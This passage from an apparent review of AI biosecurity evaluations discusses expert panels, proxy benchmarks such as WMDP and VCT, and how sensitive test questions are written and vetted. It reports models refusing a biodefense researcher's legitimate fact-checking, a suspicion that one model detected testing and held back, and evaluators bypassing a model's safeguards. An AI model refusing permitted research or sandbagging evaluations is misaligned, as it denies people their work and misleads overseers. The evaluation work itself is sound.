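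However, one exercise suggests that an evaluator can learn a good deal about expert substitution from a defensive task, without asking anyone to design a weapon. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise. The result doesn't contradict the judgement on CB-2, because a specialist with a doctorate is still some way from being one of the few hundred best people in the world.

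Outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2, but they objected to how much depended on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. For example, two of the three experts on the chemistry panel rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so replacing one person could change the result. The reviewers also thought that the RNA task might understate the model's ability, since they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources than the model. They wanted more experts, new automated tests aimed at the real obstacles, and an independent assessor with access to the unpublished evidence.

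Those requests are not equally hazardous. Adding more experts and an independent assessor would strengthen the judgement without requiring new questions, although more people would see the sensitive findings. New tests aimed at the real obstacles might well need sensitive material. The case for using such material is stronger at CB-2 than at CB-1, because the company doesn't already assume the answer at CB-2.

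Even at CB-2, the result may have mattered less than it appears to. Anthropic concluded that the new model was below the threshold, but because of the model's advanced abilities it still kept the expanded limits on dual-use biology research that it had introduced for the previous model, Mythos 5. Those limits did not depend on the result, though a finding above the threshold might have triggered further obligations.

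### The newest models

Anthropic released the next version in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the new system card, the company again judged the model to be below CB-2. The commentary quotes passages about an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Most participants (13 of 16 in the first and 14 of 16 in the second) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how new its ideas were.

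The commentator agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, describing these assessments as gathering a lot of data and then judging by feel. The commentator also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The complaint is fair, because if a developer hasn't said beforehand what result would make it act, outsiders can't tell whether the test mattered, and the developer can explain away each small increase. But a fixed score isn't an easy remedy. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.80, and the company learned little from either result that it hadn't already assumed. A better commitment might combine several kinds of evidence, such as a minimum feasibility score from a panel of a stated size.

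OpenAI is in a similar position. It rated GPT-6.2 High, so the safeguards for that level already apply, and only a finding that a model has reached Critical could still change what the company does. Both companies would need another reason, such as improving the filters, to build a new set of sensitive questions about whether a model can help a novice with a known weapon.

### What precaution costs

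Applying safeguards without first proving they are needed avoids the need for some hazardous datasets, but it burdens other people. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives some idea of how much. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company was concerned that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programs. The block let Anthropic release the model to people in other fields.

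Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though the filters still stop most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1.

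These percentages measure blocked requests, not lost research. A block is also less disruptive than it might be, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directs life scientists whose work the filters disrupt to a verification program where they can apply for looser limits. The program helps people who know they will need access and can wait for approval, but it helps less when someone runs into a filter halfway through a job.

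*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes such a case. Turner, who has worked in or near biodefense for about 15 years, was using a group of AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity tests against the published papers it cited. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject matter, and he ended up rereading the whole draft himself. One anecdote can't show how common such refusals are, but it does show that they can burden people who study the risk.

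If Anthropic is right that it reduced the blocks without weakening the protection, much of the original burden came from badly aimed filters rather than from precaution itself. Better filters reduce that burden, which weakens the case for a sensitive test. In the invented example, halving the burden of safeguards would also halve the harm at which the developer should stop relying on the sensitive test, from about 24 units to 12.

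Precaution has limits, even with better filters. With all its protections in place, Anthropic still describes the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low but not negligible, since attackers may find ways around the filters or steal the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, because anyone running the model can switch them off. It must either release the model or hold it back, and it can't reverse a release. The case for a more sensitive test is strongest when a harmless one leaves that choice in doubt.

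## Testing with harmless substitutes

A proxy task is a harmless test that stands in for a dangerous one. It can inform a decision about safeguards only if its score rises and falls with the dangerous ability. Pilots similarly practise engine failures in a simulator because the skill is too important to leave untested and a real test could kill someone. However, evaluators can seldom compare a proxy with the dangerous task in the way an airline can compare its simulator with real flights.

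### Choosing a substitute and checking it

To choose a substitute, evaluators start from the threat model and pick a step where an AI model might help. They work out what makes that step hard for people, then look for a harmless task that is hard for the same reason. If the hard part is working out why an experiment failed, the substitute needs to include a failed experiment to diagnose. A vocabulary quiz about the same organism wouldn't test that skill.

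Meta has outlined how it used safer substitutes in two tests that it built with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For the first, the experts listed the laboratory work relevant to each phase of preparing a biological attack. They matched that work to substitutes with similar properties but less potential for harm, then wrote 300 questions on practical know-how and troubleshooting. For the second, they chose 15 low-risk organisms and wrote full laboratory procedures for each, with variants for other methods and conditions. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions based on the resulting 60 procedures, and in some of them the model must spot a missing step.

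Meta keeps both tests private and classes them as high-risk, even though they are about harmless organisms. A likely reason is that anyone who knew which dangerous organism each harmless one stood for could apply the procedure to the dangerous one.

Evaluators have four main ways to take the danger out of a task:

- ask for knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of the dangerous knowledge
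- test the same skill on a benign organism or compound
- keep the technical problem but drop the weapons context
- simulate the work, so that nobody makes anything

To check a substitute, evaluators would ideally give the same models a harmless test and a dangerous one and compare the scores. Similar rankings can be misleading, because newer and larger models do better at almost everything. Even a history exam would probably rank models in much the same order as a weapons test. A convincing check has to show that, among models of similar general ability, those that score higher on the harmless test also tend to score higher on the dangerous one.

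### WMDP and its sensitivity review

The best-known substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which includes the WMDP-Bio questions mentioned earlier. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), with 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 a question. Earlier tests were mostly private and covered only a few ways of causing harm, so outside researchers had no shared test for comparing methods of removing dangerous knowledge from models.

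Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. At the bottom is general science, which a model should keep. At the top are things like weapons instructions, which nobody should publish. WMDP covers the specialist knowledge in between, and its writers had three ways of staying there:

- A precursor is something a person would have to learn before the dangerous knowledge.
- A neighbour is close to it in subject but less hazardous. This suited chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive.
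- A component is one part of a larger whole. The paper's example is a cyberweapon, which needs several working parts, so a model that knows nothing about the parts can't help much with the weapon.

Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, then wrote questions an attacker might run into along the way. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality.

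In a separate sensitivity review, domain experts flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information, each using their own judgment of the risk, and the team immediately dropped those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged every question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

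Removing every flagged question without further argument is a good, cautious rule for material that can't be withdrawn once published. But reviewers who rely on their own risk models may be applying different standards. The experts also judged questions one at a time, which makes it hard to notice a hazard that comes from the collection as a whole. And the review deliberately left out some areas of dual-use biology that were too sensitive even to list in a public benchmark, so WMDP covers the most hazardous areas least.

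Those gaps are one reason a low score can be falsely reassuring. Another is that a model may be able to look up facts it doesn't remember. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model a search tool and asking the questions again. If the score rises sharply, the first result measured the model's memory rather than the help a user could get.

A high score can mislead too. Li and colleagues note that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may recognize an answer without understanding it. They suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training ended. A much lower score on those would reveal memorization. A high score also doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a working plan.

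Developers still use the set. The four open models in Meta's 2026 comparison scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, around the 82% that GPT-4 scored in 2024. Scores this high leave little room to tell strong models apart. The chemistry questions leave more room. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2%, against about 60% for GPT-4. These comparisons are approximate because both reports use 408 chemistry questions and Meta uses 1,273 biology questions, fewer than the original paper lists.

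### The check against 122 withheld questions

The review removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, about one for every twelve that Li and colleagues published. They kept these questions private and used them to test whether WMDP-Bio is a good substitute. If it is, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

They tested this on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. Their version of unlearning pushed a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice, while keeping it steady on encyclopedia text. Both before and after unlearning, each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on WMDP-Bio.

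The table gives their scores on the public tests, as percentages. All the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| General knowledge, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |

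This is a better check than comparing a weak model with a strong one, because general knowledge hardly changed while the WMDP-Bio score fell sharply. However, the last row weakens it by showing that unlearning also left the models guessing on ordinary virology questions, so almost any virology test would have shown a similar fall. The result is equally consistent with WMDP-Bio tracking hazardous knowledge and with both sets tracking virology in general.

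The match may also come partly from how Li and colleagues built the experiment. The hazardous text they used for unlearning included the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and the withheld questions probably drew on similar papers. The private set also has only 122 questions, so at a true accuracy of 65%, chance alone can move the score by 8 or 9 points in either direction, which could hide a moderate difference between the sets.

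The larger limit is that both sets are multiple-choice. The check shows only that a model which picks right answers to the public questions also picks right answers to more sensitive ones. It involved two models from the 2024 era, and neither had to plan an experiment or design anything, so it can't show that WMDP predicts design ability in current models. It also doesn't cover chemistry. A stronger check would take models that know ordinary virology equally well but score differently on WMDP-Bio, and test them on withheld tasks in another format.

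### Troubleshooting in virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to get closer to measuring practical skill. It tests how well a model can help when a virology experiment goes wrong. As noted earlier, SecureBio recorded a score of about 61% for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

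A model could get a score like that by finding shortcuts in the wording. SecureBio has since written a second version, VCT-v2, that is harder to game. The same variant again scored about 61%, so shortcuts probably explain little of the result.

Smaller differences in scores are less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on both versions and did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialized knowledge. Test conditions can affect scores almost as much as the choice of model. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's World-Class Biology score from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had web search switched on and the comparison models' runs did not.

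This mixed result is a change from a few models ago. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model tested before it on three of the four knowledge tests. Progress in this kind of knowledge may have slowed, or the tests may have few questions left that a better model could newly get right. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

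The VCT probably overstates how much a model would help a beginner, because its written questions already describe clearly what went wrong. A beginner may not notice the fault or know which details to mention. The Active Site trial showed that a model's strength on written troubleshooting doesn't guarantee that beginners will do better in the lab. The Scale Labs study *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found a similar gap on computer-based work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

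A test can also underestimate what a model can do. The full VCT includes images, so a model that reads images badly may score low and still give good advice to someone who describes the problem in words. Meta used only the 101 text questions, so scores on them aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the text questions, nearly double the expert baseline.

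A revealing study would give beginners real, harmless experiments that had failed and let them ask models for help in their own words. If models with higher scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) didn't help them fix more of the experiments, the VCT would be measuring something beginners can't use.

### The same skill on something benign

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND had models do protein design instead of answering questions about it. They gave seven models the design tool ESM3 and asked each to produce a changed version of a known protein. One target was green fluorescent protein, which is well studied and doesn't come from a pathogen. The other was a protein from the influenza virus. Running both tasks let the researchers see where the harmless one was a good substitute for the more sensitive one.

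A harmless substitute can measure a model's ability when safeguards would interfere with a direct test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either refused the influenza task or ran into content filters, so their ability on it could not be measured. Both worked on the harmless version, which used a fluorescent protein, with only a few refusals, and did well overall.

Among the models that attempted both tasks, results on the fluorescent protein generally improved when Lee and colleagues added more biological detail to the instructions, but results on the influenza protein got worse. The influenza data were more complicated and came from two databases instead of one. The tool also comes with a tutorial on redesigning the fluorescent protein, which a model could adapt. A good score on the harmless target would therefore have made these models seem more reliable with less familiar material than they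 were.

Testing with the fluorescent protein could also understate a model's ability. Grok 4.3 often gave up because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions described the machine as powerful enough. Lee and colleagues think a user could have corrected this with a short reply, so Grok's score underestimates what a person could do with the model. Rerunning the failed attempts with someone available to answer questions would show how large the underestimate is.

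The task was too easy to reveal differences among the best models, and open models did about as well as closed ones. No one made the proteins in a laboratory. A model passed if it operated the tool properly and produced a plausible file, which is only a small part of designing a protein that works.

### Leaving out the weapons context

An evaluator can sometimes remove a technical problem's purpose without changing the problem itself. Lee and colleagues also wrote 61 questions about choosing the right software for a biological task. In 32 of them, the task is a function with no wider purpose, such as generating a protein structure. The other 29 describe a particular project that carries some risk. Each model answered every question both by choosing from a list of 53 tools and by naming a tool without a list.

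Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the questions without context when they could choose from the list. On the questions with context, many scores were between roughly 30% and 70%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also scored lower on them.

The researchers wrote the two sets separately instead of adding context to the same questions, so the second set may simply be harder, as they acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that models know the tools but can't apply that knowledge to a real project. An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking each question with and without its context, and comparing only the pairs that a model answered both times. If scores still fell with the context included, removing it would make models look more capable than they are. If scores rose, the context must contain useful clues, and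 removing it would make models look less capable than they are.

DualChem, a benchmark published in October 2026, asks about procedures that could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale AI developed it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body that tests AI models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly.

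Scale and CAISSI keep the questions private so that models can't train on them, which makes memorization a less likely explanation for a high score than it is with WMDP. A high score is still hard to interpret, because any model that is good at chemistry should do well on dual-use chemistry. DualChem may therefore not distinguish an excellent laboratory assistant from a dangerous one. FedScoop also gives no score for human chemists, so a reader can't tell whether 67% is impressive.

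Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to study how much a novice could gain from a model. An uplift trial using the same questions would measure that gain, which accuracy alone doesn't. A low DualChem score could also understate the risk if a model did badly on the broad mix of chemistry but well on the few topics that matter most for weapons. Comparing DualChem scores with scores on a small restricted set covering those topics would reveal the mismatch.

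The benchmark also tests models' behaviour. Models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way the researchers had expected. These results are harder to judge than those of a plain refusal test, because answering an ambiguous chemistry question is often right.

Two exploratory OpenAI tests, which Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, are even less directly about weapons. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics hadn't yet made public. In EUREKA-Bench, a model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to foresee, which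 a list of known dangers would miss.

An advantage of Bio-Probe is that its answers can't have been in published training data. But it has only 21 results, so each makes up nearly 5% of the test, and a few lucky guesses could change a model's score substantially. Both tests are also only distantly related to the outcome of concern. A model could be an inventive programmer and still have poor ideas about pathogens, or the reverse. One point of comparison is the exercise in which two pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at coming up with threats. If models with high novelty scores kept doing badly in such exercises, EUREKA-Bench would be a poor guide to this danger.

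### Simulated laboratory work

The same system card describes the simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms mentioned earlier. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the organisms' DNA and design a two-stage assessment of its first findings. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples and interpret the data, with no guidance once the run began.

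The evaluators assumed an advanced, well-supplied facility. That is reasonable for estimating what a model could do for a state or a large company, but it would exaggerate how much the model could help someone in a makeshift laboratory. A simulation also contains only the accidents that its programmers thought to include. But it may underestimate a model too, by rejecting an unusual method that would work or failing a model that needed one hint from a human colleague.

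In a commentary on the system card, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra slipped slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and made small net progress on those for Critical, while Sequitur found large improvements. The commentator suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and held back. OpenAI did find more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, which gives the suspicion some support. But it doesn't explain why the model would hold back on the other tests and then do so well in the simulation. A simpler explanation is that the model improved at long, unsupervised work but not at shorter tasks. If so, a developer relying only on short tests would have missed the change.

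Researchers could check whether the simulation is realistic by testing a sample of the model's plans, both those that succeeded in simulation and those that failed, on the same benign organisms in a real laboratory. If the plans that failed in simulation worked as often as those that succeeded, the simulated score would mean little.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes plans to study how well novices perform harmless proxy tasks in a laboratory. In a separate project, OpenAI had GPT-5 suggest changes to a laboratory procedure, then suggest more after receiving the results of new experiments. OpenAI ran this project partly to inform its biosecurity assessments, using a benign system in a tightly controlled setting.

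Medical research can supply physical evidence too, though it can be hard to tell how much a particular model contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result doesn't show what GPT-6.2 could have achieved alone. The tests also weren't meant as a proxy for weapons work, and designing a protein that attaches to a medical target is little evidence of the other skills an attacker would need.

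### Checking again as models change

A substitute that worked for one generation of models may fail for the next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for signs of this using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a group of harder tasks still is. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

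An evaluator could use this method to drop questions that no longer separate strong models from weak ones, and so get more information from a harmless set. The method can't establish that the remaining questions predict dangerous capabilities, because a question can separate models well and still test the wrong skill.

Checking a harmless test requires someone to keep some sensitive material. Li and colleagues could check WMDP only because they had 122 questions that they judged too hazardous to publish. Halving the margin of error in their check would take about four times as many, or nearly 500. Sets of that size would be a substantial hazard if every developer wrote its own, but the hazard would be much smaller if a single trusted evaluator held the questions and used them to check the harmless tests that everyone else runs.

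## Writing and reviewing the questions

Before testing any models, the developers of a sensitive test decide what it should cover, find people who can write the questions, and discard any that turn out to be wrong, useless or too dangerous to keep. Three papers from December 2025 describe this work in unusual detail. They cover the Biothreat Benchmark Generation (BBG) framework, which the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group used to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of prompts about bacterial weapons.

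| Stage | Went in | Came out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing what an attacker must do | An outline by the team | 117 tasks | 10 biosecurity experts |
| Writing questions for each task | 2,991 questions | 1,361 | Project researchers |
| Turning them into prompts for a model | More than 7,000 candidates | 1,010 | The project team, partly by trying web searches |
| Piloting on one model | 1,010 prompts, run in several versions | 942 answers to grade | 15 experts graded the answers |

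### Setting the scope

A team that just collects hard questions can end up with a falsely reassuring average score. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, give the example of a model that fails 75% of a test but correctly answers the 25% of questions that together explain how to do one weapons task. They therefore divided an attack into stages before anyone wrote a question, so that they could trace each result to a particular task.

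The ten experts had worked for organizations including the White House science office, the FBI and several universities. They covered planning and secrecy as well as laboratory work, because an attacker can fail at any of these. The team asked them to leave out anything common to all terrorism and to choose tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can design harmful mutations, based its eight risk categories on rules and official guidance rather than on experts' ideas about attackers. Its sources include the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance and the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can check such categories against public documents, but the categories may miss new dangers because regulators mostly write about those they already know.

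Experts also have blind spots. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on their project had ever planned a biological attack, so everyone was reasoning from past cases. If they overlooked part of an attack, the scores wouldn't reveal it, because no question would cover that part. Open-ended red-teaming might, and they recommend using it alongside the written questions. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for concentrating on tasks and having no explicit scale for how a series of requests escalates towards misuse.

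A leak is also more dangerous when the scope is well organized. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets out design principles for tests of AI agents in biology, recommends tasks that match the successive steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. It also recommends minimizing information hazards, which conflicts with the first aim. The BBG team judged that its broad categories added little to the published literature, but that the ordered list of 117 tasks could serve as a "blueprint". The team restricts the list to vetted users and, after a hazard review, also cut details from the published outline.

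### Finding and vetting the writers

OpenAI worked with the contractor Gryphon Scientific to write the questions and marking rubrics for an early test of GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI chose the firm for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. For SecureBio's refusal test, described in *BioTIER* (2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand.

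The BBG team chose seven experts and eight graduate students or similar people with little or no technical background in biology to write its questions, because a real attacker may not ask what a specialist would ask. A team of only experts might write questions that a beginner would never think of. Models would probably do well on such a test by themselves but much worse when beginners use them, though that gap can have other causes.

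Vetting has to establish that contributors are competent and can be trusted with the material. Published accounts cover competence in much more detail. In the Scale Labs study of novices, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, participants agreed not to share the confidential questions. This agreement discourages careless talk, but it won't stop someone who joined to copy the test. Background checks would help, but they take time and shrink an already small pool of specialists. It seems reasonable to save the strictest checks for people who will see answers or large parts of the set.

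### Drafting and discarding

At least three people, including one expert, wrote questions for each BBG task. The team assigned five writers, including two experts, to the tasks where the experts thought AI could help an attacker most. The writers produced about 26 questions per task.

Project researchers then removed questions that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI. A second group merged duplicates and corrected wording. They also set aside questions about terrorism in general and some that were specific enough to belong in the next stage. These steps left fewer than half of the questions.

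The cuts don't necessarily mean the questions were poorly drafted, since several people writing questions for the same task will repeat each other. The paper gives only the total number cut. A breakdown by reason would be more informative, because many incomprehensible questions would point to bad instructions, and many duplicates across different tasks would suggest that the tasks overlap.

The surviving questions described what an attacker would want to know, but the team still needed prompts to type into a model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected candidate prompts that people wrote through a web-based process, along with others from red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates, checking quality and testing what each prompt added over a web search, they kept about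 one in seven.

Removing many questions during review can leave gaps in a dataset's coverage. The BioTIER team checked its approved prompts for missing themes and types of request, then commissioned more prompts to cover them. The new prompts went through the same three rounds of review as the first batch. In the BBG pilot, the percentages for the smallest category are all multiples of about 5.6, so it probably contained only 18 answers. One different answer would change that category's result by about 5.6 percentage points.

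The team should delete discarded questions or guard them at least as closely as the ones it keeps. When reviewers reject a question as too sensitive to use, they mark it as one of the most hazardous in the project, so a collection of these rejected questions could be more dangerous than the finished test.

### Testing what a question adds over web search

The BBG team wanted every prompt to be hard to answer with an ordinary search engine, so that a good answer from a model would imply some uplift. It kept prompts for any of four reasons:

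- the information might not be on the web
- the prompt required analysis beyond simple searches
- finding everything would take a long time, possibly several hours
- the search produced a wrong answer

This is much cheaper than an uplift trial because it needs no control group. It is also cruder, because it does not distinguish a model that saves someone an afternoon of reading from one that supplies something they could never have found. The pilot found little difference among the four groups of prompts, with 9.4% to 11.6% of answers in each group crossing the lower of its two combined risk thresholds.

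The test also depends on who does the searching, because an unskilled or hurried searcher will often fail and let too many easy prompts survive. The team could detect this by giving a sample of the surviving prompts to a better searcher and counting how many that person can answer. It would need to repeat this check periodically because the web changes.

### Checking answers without a key

B3 has no answer key. Experts read and grade each model's answers, so the question writers never have to write down the correct answers, which would be the part of the test most useful to a reader. Developers also can't train a model on official answers.

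Some versions of the B3 test name real weapons agents. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, justify this by arguing that harmless substitutes can mislead. The public record on dangerous organisms often contains less about laboratory work and more about the history of weapons programs than the record on harmless ones, so a model's knowledge may differ too. Other versions leave a blank for the organism, or for both the organism and the place, which would let an evaluator store the sensitive names separately.

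Leaving out the answer key mostly delays the hazard rather than removing it, because after the pilot the team had 942 answers that experts had graded for accuracy, completeness and danger.

A team can also leave parts out of a marking rubric. Reflection, the developer of the open model Beam, did this in a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan a piece of dangerous laboratory work, ten using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Nemesys Insights and two outside specialists wrote a rubric with 14 items, omitting several key ones so that the rubric would not itself be an information hazard.

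Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which model helps more. The missing rubric items may not have contributed to the low scores, since the task was very hard for beginners. But graders can't score how well a plan handles key items that the rubric leaves out. To measure how much the omissions affected the scores, a second expert could regrade a sample of the plans using a complete, closely held rubric.

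### What the pilot found

The BBG team tried B3 on one openly available model. They bypassed the model's safeguards to get as many answers as possible to grade, and it refused only about 8.1% of the prompts. They withheld the model's name, partly because publicizing such a low refusal rate could help someone choose it. After combining two runs and removing duplicates, refusals and nonsense, they had 942 answers. In a few cases the model had mistaken the name of a bacterium for that of a vegetable.

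The experts gave the answers average scores of 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. With a cautious threshold of 6, 10.0% of the answers scored high on all three, and with a threshold of 8, 1.0% did. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

That conclusion depends on how the dangerous answers were distributed. Ten percent of 942 is about 94 answers, which might be of little use together if they were scattered across the 117 tasks. But if many of them covered the same task, they might explain it fully. The framework was designed to expose this problem, but the published results are broken down only by the nine broad categories. The team may have had good reason not to publish a breakdown by task, but whoever decides on safeguards would need to see it.

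The pilot also exposed some practical faults. Three of the 15 experts used a prototype grading tool that sometimes skipped questions, and all three eventually switched to the older tool. The team had prepared backup copies in case this happened, and a script checked the results for missing values.

The paper still contains some errors. One measure counts answers that score high either on danger or on both accuracy and completeness. At the cautious threshold, the overall figure is 47.6%, but the figures for individual categories range from about 76% to 94%, which is impossible if they measure the same thing. In the first category, 17.9% of answers passed on danger and 32.9% on completeness, so at most 50.8% could have passed on this measure, but the paper gives 90.2%. The 10% figure doesn't depend on these numbers, but someone outside the team should probably check the arithmetic as well as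 the biology.

The pilot used only one model, so it couldn't show whether the prompts distinguish strong models from weak ones. Almost 88% of the answers were already above the lower accuracy threshold, so better models may differ mainly in how complete their answers are.

### Amazon's alternative: plans in place of questions

Amazon and Nemesys Insights developed a method in which non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks and experts grade them (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The organizers gave participants only a scenario and a list of stages to cover, so the method doesn't need a long list of technical questions.

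Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. Staff checked that each registrant had too little training in the relevant field to count as an expert. For every weapon class except nuclear, they also required at least one college-level course, so that participants could follow a model's advice. The paper gives much less detail on whether anyone checked that participants were trustworthy. Its text gives a final total of 527 participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 531.

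Participants worked in one of three groups. The first planned for a day with ordinary internet access, then revised that plan with a model on the second day. The second used only the internet, and the third had the model from the start. Comparing the groups shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve one they already have.

The graders included 46 technical experts, divided almost evenly among the four classes of weapon, and 32 experts on the operations of terrorists and other violent groups. Some served in more than one role, so there were 67 people in all. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used a model.

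To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Other criteria were whether experts rated at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, and whether such plans seemed likely enough to succeed. The table gives the results, with the threshold for each likelihood in brackets.

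| Weapon class | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not rated |

Only the radiological plans met every criterion. Amazon added training data and updated its filters, and the model fell below the thresholds in a repeat test.

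The comparison with groups that had no model is the most convincing part of Amazon's evaluation. The likelihood criteria are weaker because Amazon based each threshold on how often known plots of that kind had succeeded. Few radiological plots have got far, so the radiological threshold is very low. The chemical and biological plans would have passed it too. The criteria also can't measure uplift on their own, because they don't compare plans written with and without the model.

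Another criterion required that more than 70% of the model-assisted plans involve at least one technical instruction from the model. Software identified these instructions by keywords. The share was at least 96% for every class of weapon, so the criterion was easy to meet and adds almost nothing to the decision.

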